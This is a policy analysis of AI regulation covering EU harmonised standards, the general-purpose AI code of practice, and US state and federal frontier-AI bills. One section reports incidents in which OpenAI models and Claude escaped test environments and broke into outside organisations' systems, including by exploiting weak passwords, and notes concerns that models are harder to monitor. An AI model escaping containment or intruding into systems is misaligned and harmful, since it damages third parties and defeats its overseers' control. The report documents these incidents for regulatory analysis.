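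The delay has a lasting effect because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market. A system sold before the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

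In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who warned that the exemption encourages companies to release their riskiest systems early. The exemption may be narrower in practice, because developers update software often and a major update could end it. But the risk of losing it also gives developers a reason to avoid major updates, including ones that would make a system safer.

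Companies could legally have met the Act's high-risk duties without harmonised standards by using their own methods. The duties on general-purpose models started in August 2025 with only a code of practice to support them, and the 2026 amendment did not change that date. But the lack of standards gave companies and governments a strong argument that compliance would cost too much.

### From a legal duty to a company's procedures

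EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing a product, checking it and correcting mistakes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework that companies in any sector can use for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life.

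For a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, turning Article 17 into procedures might look like this:

| Article 17 requires | The company would | It would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for testing, and how often to test | Compare rankings of equally qualified men and women before each release | How large a difference is acceptable |
| Procedures for managing data | Record where its training data came from and how staff selected it | Whether past hiring decisions are a fair guide |
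| Monitoring after sale | Collect complaints and rejection rates from employers | When a pattern is bad enough to withdraw the tool |
| Clear responsibilities for managers and staff | Name the person who approves each release | How much authority to give the testers |

An auditor can check almost everything in the middle column. The right-hand column is harder to check, because a standard that covers every sector can hardly set one acceptable error rate for both hiring software and medical devices. One company might accept a gap of two percentage points between men and women while another accepts six, and both could have orderly procedures. The second company might still break discrimination law or the Act's other requirements, such as the duty to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". That phrase also doesn't specify who judges or by what measure.

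The Commission wants harmonised standards to limit such discretion. Under its checklist for reviewing them, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and others should be able to reproduce the tests. But removing a company's discretion means giving it to the committee. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. A committee that wrote M would face the same problem when it decided how much help with a biological weapon counts as a failed test.

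Article 40 applies the presumption of conformity to Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption covering both sections, and the Commission cited EN 18286, so in practice authorities will probably accept that the presumption extends to Article 17. Some legal uncertainty remains, however, because legislators did not correct the wording of Article 40.

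### Standards as law, and the right to read them

The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, after an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, sued a supplier over defective stone. In its reasoning, the Court stressed the Commission's control over the standards, including "detailed monitoring" of the private bodies' work. The Commission later tightened its procedures, for example by writing guidance for officials who review standards and moving citations of standards to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation.

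Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need access to the law. The ruling made it harder to justify charging people to read the standards.

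The Commission reads this judgment narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose cited standards on request, but says that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, so releasing them would only harm the standards bodies commercially. On that reasoning, EN 18286 became open to disclosure requests on 14 October 2026, after the committee had made all its choices. The public can comment on drafts during the enquiry but cannot follow the earlier arguments that shaped the text.

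Disclosure on request also gives the public less access than free publication would. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion by the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, calls for easier public access. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, so if standards were free, somebody would have to replace that income. The ruling also creates a difficulty for a test like M. Once the Commission cited M, people could ask for a copy, and officials who wanted to withhold dangerous details would probably have to rely on the separate exception for public security.

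### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The Commission replied that it could not publish the experts' affiliations because it did not have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. The Commission defended industry's central role, arguing that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents"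 made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint. An independent expert could be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount is also little guide to who has the time to write text and attend every meeting. The trade union confederation ETUC (2026) told a CEN and CENELEC event that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. It would need 34 experts to influence the vote of every national member, and it described its right to submit an opinion on a standard as having "limited teeth".

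Still, the committee is more open than the complaint suggests. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting, and all four follow JTC 21. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The small-business group SBS chairs the group drafting the risk and quality management standards, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps pay for this work, but ETUC's operating grant averages only €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI.

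The Ombudsman found no maladministration in a decision on 25 November 2026, according to its case page for the reply by the European Commission (2026). The decision clears the Commission of breaking its administrative duties, but does not establish that the balance of interests on the committee is fair.

The balance would be harder to achieve in standards for frontier testing. Consumer groups and unions can often explain what a hiring tool does to people without knowing how to build one. Far fewer people outside the developers have tested an unreleased frontier model, so a committee would need public testing institutes and academics with real access to models, and someone would have to pay for their time.

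### International work on advanced models

The EU could save time by using an international standard. The main source would be SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers the work of both SC 42 and JTC 21. CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full as a European standard, but under the AI Act the Commission's request allows this only if the standard is compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives.

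ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI in an organisation, failed that test. The Commission found that it used "risk" in a different sense from Article 17 and had a different overall purpose. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to people. The ISSB and the EU differ in much the same way over sustainability reporting. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard, EN 18286, even though ISO/IEC 42001 was already available and covered a similar subject.

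SC 42's work on testing is closer to frontier safety. In 2025 its programme included a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119, with planned parts on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and on systems that generate text. A common method for red teaming would help laboratories compare results, but it would not by itself determine which dangers they must look for or which result should stop a release. If SC 42 keeps to the usual five-year revision cycle, the methods could also fall far behind the models.

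## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The code of practice turns the AI Act's broad duties into specific commitments, and frontier developers use it in place of a harmonised standard. Outside experts wrote the code for the Commission, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. Following it gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026 and had not used it by early December.

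### Outside authors and a public convener

The AI Act required the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to help outsiders draw up a code by 2 May 2025. The Office appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 experts developed the text with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

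The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the chairs wrote the text throughout. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

Even so, drafting took only a little over nine months from the first plenary meeting. The quality management standard EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's first request to its citation in the Official Journal. The code was faster partly because it contains less technical detail. The chairs could also reject comments without needing anyone's vote, whereas national bodies vote on European standards and power companies can vote down a NERC draft. Developers still had some influence, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main firms refuse to sign it.

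The code is a mixed case because the Commission did not write it but chose the authors, ran the process and then judged the result. The authors had no permanent organisation like the IASB behind them, so no private body is responsible for updating the text. The AI Act instead tasks the AI Office with encouraging revisions.

### From publication to supervision

Before the code could take legal effect, Article 56 of the AI Act required the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, to assess whether it covered the Act's duties on model developers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission confirmed the code on 1 August 2025, the day before those duties began to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives this assessment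 to the Commission. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion but no longer shares the decision with the member states.

A developer joins the code by sending the AI Office a signed form. It can then show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this will mean less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act gives some support for the expectation of smaller fines, because the Commission must consider a firm's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

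Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the code creates no new binding obligations. If a signatory breaks a commitment, the Commission must still establish a breach of the Act before it can fine the firm for inadequate safety measures. California's SB 53 is stricter in this respect, since a large developer breaks the law by departing from its own published framework.

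A developer that does not sign the code must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a developer compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, so even a developer that rejects the code may have to justify its measures against it. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

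Some lawyers have described the benefit of signing too generously. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) refers to a "presumption of compliance", but the preamble to the 2026 amendment states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Suppose a developer uses the biological-weapons test M and the Commission doubts that M is good enough. The developer's position would depend on where M came from:

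| Source of M | What the developer must show | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|---|
| A method chosen under the code | That it followed the code | Accept this as evidence, or find the measures inadequate under the Act |
| The developer's own method, without signing | That M meets the Act's requirements | Assess M on its merits |
| A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | That it followed the standard | Presume compliance unless there is proof to the contrary |

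The third row is hypothetical for now, though a harmonised standard for frontier models may one day replace the code.

### Whether the code could become binding

The original Act let the European Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that does not need a new law. Approval would have given the code "general validity" in the EU. The Act did not define that phrase, so it was unclear whether an approved code would have bound firms that had not signed it. The Commission still described this approval power in its guidance on a separate code for labelling AI-generated content.

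In July 2026, legislators removed the power to formally approve codes, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and that formal approval is therefore not strictly necessary. The amendment kept the fallback in Article 56(9), which lets the Commission write common rules for model developers if no code was ready by August 2025 or if the code is inadequate. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the labelling code.

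The Commission therefore cannot make the current code binding on everyone. It could perhaps reverse its finding that the code is adequate and write its own rules, but that would undermine a text that most leading Western developers have agreed to follow. Otherwise it would need new legislation. In accounting, by contrast, the Commission turns a private standard into law because it has found the standard good enough.

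### Which models carry systemic risk

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The same model trained on half as much text would fall below it.

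A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to present systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not present such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It would consider factors such as the model's capabilities, the types of data it handles and how many businesses and people use it. The Commission notes that it can amend parts of the Act, including the threshold, by delegated act.

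The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 operations in SB 53, and the EU has no revenue test, so a small company that trains a large enough model has the same basic duties as Google. The Commission can also designate models that developers have given dangerous capabilities with less computing power, but only if someone notices those capabilities.

### What the safety chapter requires

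In its safety framework, a signatory must define risk levels in advance, usually by what a model can do, and say which level it would accept. During training, it runs lighter tests at points chosen beforehand, such as after a certain amount of computation.

Before release, the developer must identify the model's systemic risks. The code requires every signatory to consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
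- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For biological weapons, the developer would test the model using the best current methods, estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compare the result with the level of risk it had said it would accept. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, or withhold it. It must also protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft.

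Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The developer sends the AI Office a report explaining its tests and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. After release it has to keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Incident involving the model | First report within |
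|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code is much more precise about these deadlines than about when a model is safe enough to release. It doesn't prescribe a test like M or a score at which a developer must stop a release. Two signatories could use different tests, accept different levels of risk and both follow the code. The AI Office can challenge their reasoning, but it has no common threshold to enforce.

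Even the organisational duties need interpretation. Commitment 8 requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on what this means. It distinguishes four roles (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance) and includes a detailed checklist. Signatories also discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. This guidance may make practice more uniform without reopening the text, which has not changed since July 2025.

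The code reduces paperwork for smaller firms more than it reduces their safety work. The safety chapter lets small and medium-sized companies, and "small mid-caps" just above that size, put less detail in their reports to the AI Office if they lack the capacity. They can also ask the Office for help with testing. But they still have to evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report incidents.

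### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, plus xAI.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others |

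Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must use other means to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

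Some signatories had reservations. Google's Kent Walker worried that the Act and code could slow AI development in Europe. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation seems overstated, since Meta refused and can still sell its models in the EU, but the prospect of closer scrutiny did put pressure on firms.

The split also shows that a developer can sign only some chapters of a voluntary code. xAI accepted the chapter on severe risks and left out the parts it disliked, much as a jurisdiction might omit a passage from an accounting standard it adopts. This was a fairly good outcome for safety. The absence of Chinese developers matters more, because several of them release capable models whose weights anyone can download. The Act applies to them if they place models on the EU market, whether or not they sign the code.

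### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) explains that models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until August 2027.

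The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could therefore have to pay €600 million, while one with revenue of €100 million could have to pay €15 million, or 15% of its revenue. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, which should protect small developers from the maximum in most cases.

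The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Developers risk a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

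The Commission did not name the developers that received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A request therefore doesn't mean a developer has broken the rules, and outsiders can't use the requests to compare signatories with other firms.

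The Commission is also drafting rules that would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine each time the AI Office took one of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, companies would see the evidence in the file only through outside advisers.

### The first serious test

The best evidence so far on signatories' conduct comes from incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that a testing partner had misconfigured an exercise, which gave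 the model Claude real internet access. Claude then entered the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

The Commission sent both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both, possibly in December 2026 or else in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

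The incidents show that precautions failed at two signatories, but not that either company broke the code. The code mostly requires developers to assess risks carefully and respond to them, and a developer could do that and still make a mistake. The Commission would have to find out whether the companies had foreseen that a model might escape during a test, and whether their safeguards were reasonable given what they knew.

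The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. The Commission's case looks stronger if the models were already on sale or closely related to ones that were. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act has a serious gap, since a model can evidently attack other organisations before its release.

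There is little public evidence on how well other signatories comply. The code relies heavily on developers' self-reporting, much of which goes to the AI Office in confidence. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several non-profit groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about computing power and test results. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own model evaluations and opened a channel for whistleblowers, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites doubts about the Office's staffing.

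## American frontier AI laws and bills

No American law on frontier AI makes a private safety standard binding yet. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, but all three let each developer choose the tests in its own safety framework. Several bills in Congress would go further. One, the FRONTIER Act, would have the federal government license private organisations to judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough.

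### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its full duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply to developers above its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, these developers must also publish a report before releasing a model, covering its intended uses and summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

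SB 53 does much less to bring outside standards into law than endorsing them would. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, as the bill is formally named, only requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national, international and industry standards, which leaves it free to reject them. The Governor of California (2025) overstated this requirement by summarising it as describing how the developer "has incorporated" those standards.

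HITRUST, which sells security certifications, presents certification in *Understanding California's SB 53 Law for AI Governance and Compliance* as a way to reduce the risk of breaking the law. Certification may help a developer keep good records, but it does not count as compliance under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. ARI praised that version because it would have allowed action against companies that fail to protect the public. The governor signed the bill only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it much closer to California's law and removed the ban.

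The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Like California's law, it applies the revenue test only to "large" developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the same as California's maximum.

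Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the law has the same transparency requirements as the other two, so it presumably also leaves the choice of standards to developers. It adds an annual independent audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says that the audits start in 2028 and that no other state requires them.

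The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety policies. Suppose one company promises to run the biological-weapons test M before every release but skips it once, while another promises only a short questionnaire and always completes it. The auditor would criticise the first company and pass the second, even if the questionnaire could never detect a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, which Transformer takes as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

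Possible next steps for the states include accrediting auditors and setting safety standards. A California bill, SB 813, would do some of this. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would create a new state commission to write minimum standards for checking compliance with California law and advanced standards that reflect the best current practice. The commission would write these standards itself rather than endorse a private body's text.

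Colorado came closer to endorsement in a 2024 law on AI used for decisions such as hiring. A company accused of breaking the law could defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected the problem and otherwise followed a recognised framework. The law named the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission considered unsuitable for the AI Act. In 2025, before any company could use the defence, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

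### The FRONTIER Act's three groups

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. They split the draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the safety part, H.R. 9925, which was introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

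The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts these developers by revenue and by AI spending, each totaled over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies.

| Group | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
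| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

The revenue figures cover three years, so $5 billion amounts to less than $1.7 billion a year. A developer must also pass both tests to enter a higher group, so a start-up that spent $2 billion on AI and had $40 million in revenue would need neither a framework nor an audit, whatever its model could do. The earlier draft was even weaker because it excluded every developer with revenue of $50 million or less.

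A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That seems a mistake, because the bill's stated aim is to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with fewer operations, the computing threshold should fall.

### Following a framework and having a good one

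A large developer's annual auditor would do much the same job as an auditor in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. If a framework included M, the auditor would look for evidence that staff had run it before each release. The verifier would judge whether M could detect a dangerous model and whether the developer's response to a bad result was strong enough.

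The federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to issue regulations on their content within 180 days of the act becoming law, and would then review the regulations at least once a year. The regulations must address every subject the bill lists for a framework, including how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods".

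This resembles California's wording, without the word "standards". But the Under Secretary could perhaps use it to make a private standard part of federal law by requiring every framework to include a named edition of M, which would be incorporation by reference. The bill does not oblige the Under Secretary to adopt any outside text.

Under the verifier's benchmark, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways.

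A natural way to apply this benchmark is to compare a model's expected benefits with its expected losses. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $50 billion. The model passes if its expected benefits are $60 billion and fails if they are $40 billion. If the true chance of disaster is 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and the model fails in both cases. Verifiers cannot reliably tell 1% from 3%, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether the model passes.

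The benchmark also lets a popular model carry more risk than an unpopular one with the same safeguards. Customers and the developer would get much of the benefit, while many of the people at risk might never use the model. M could instead have a fixed result that stops a release, however profitable the model is.

### What a verifier could do

An organisation that wants a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the plan was adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. The verifier would then assess its client continuously, including models that the client uses only internally, on this timetable:

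| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Verifier sends a report to the government and the developer | At least every six months |
| Developer tells the verifier what it will correct | Within 14 days of receiving the report |
| Verifier gives its opinion of those plans | Within 7 days of receiving them |
| Developer sends the government a response that includes the opinion | Within 30 days of receiving the report |
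| Developer publishes a redacted version of the report | Within 30 days of receiving it |

The verifier could not force the developer to make changes or block a release itself. The July text lists penalties for developers that refuse access or fail to submit their responses, but not for those that ignore a recommended correction. The licensing regulations would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so the Under Secretary might be able to close that gap.

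A FRONTIER verifier could only report, recommend and refer cases to the government. These limits should help the design in court, because the Fifth Circuit struck down the horseracing Authority's enforcement powers.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on new findings. Anyone who broke an order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

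The government would therefore have strong powers in an emergency but much weaker ones before it. If a verifier concluded that M missed a quarter of dangerous models, but had no evidence that the model then in use was one of them, the developer could disagree, publish a redacted report and continue as before. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promoted the verification approach, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps before an emergency.

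The bill also describes the new office in little detail. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for creating the Under Secretary, on whom nearly everything depends, in a single line of the definitions. Registration fees would cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund licensing and the review of verifiers' work separately.

### The revised bill and its rivals

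The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws of the kind the bill targeted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this limit on states and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

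Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated version of the bill on 19 November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version does not override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits. The bill still relies on independent verifiers and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking. He had earlier offered mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws, and the loss of that trade may be one reason he is no longer a sponsor.

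Two stronger proposals appeared in the following weeks. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce.

| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
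| Who writes the standard? | Developers write their own frameworks; no binding federal safety standards | The new regulator sets up the evaluation regime | The government sets safety standards |
| Who tests? | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block release? | The government, if a model is dangerous | The government, whose approval every covered model needs | The Secretary of Commerce, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

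None of the three bills would give a private standards body the role that the IASB has in EU accounting. MONITOR and FRONTIER would use private organisations to check developers, while SAFE would rely on the government for standards and tests. A private text such as M could still influence the tests under any of the bills, but only if officials, verifiers or developers chose to use it.

SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight of development too, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency powers would apply almost immediately,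 which should make that delay less dangerous.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from House members Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, that would have the National Security Agency review the most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Congress gave the SEC similar deadlines for stockbrokers' rules, but a late decision on a dangerous model could do more harm than one on a brokerage fee.

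Schiff argues that competition and the profit motive make voluntary safeguards hard to sustain. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* presents this as a response to the Trump administration's preference for industry commitments, including an accord on safety principles that the president called "morally binding". Congress has little time to act on the argument this year. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

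### Why let verifiers compete?

The case for licensed private regulators comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that a government decide what outcome it wants, license several private regulators and require each company to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for customers, while the government would supervise them and could withdraw their licences.

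For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles. One private regulator might inspect the software closely and another might rely on long road tests. Car companies would choose the cheaper method, and the government would accept either as long as crashes stayed below the limit. Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that private regulators could profit from inventing better ways to check it.

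Unlike the American system for stockbrokers, this idea involves competition among oversight bodies. A broker that finds FINRA too strict cannot move to a more lenient body, or to one that gets the same results at half the cost.

King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, similarly praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. That would make M easier to revise. A verifier that learned models could recognise the test could switch to M2 without waiting for Congress or, unless the licensing rules said otherwise, a new regulation. A rival that kept using M could lose its licence, because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods have become obsolete.

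Private verifiers of AI safety are hard to judge by outcomes. A government can count car crashes and see within months which regulators are failing, but catastrophes are rare, so a bad verifier can look good for a long time. If its careless work left a 1% chance of disaster each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would have to inspect the verifier's methods instead of waiting for results, which requires some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

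The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this. The Under Secretary would approve each verifier's methods before licensing it and could order an extra assessment to check whether another assessor reaches the same findings. These are sensible precautions, but they make the system less like a market in which the government sets only the goal.

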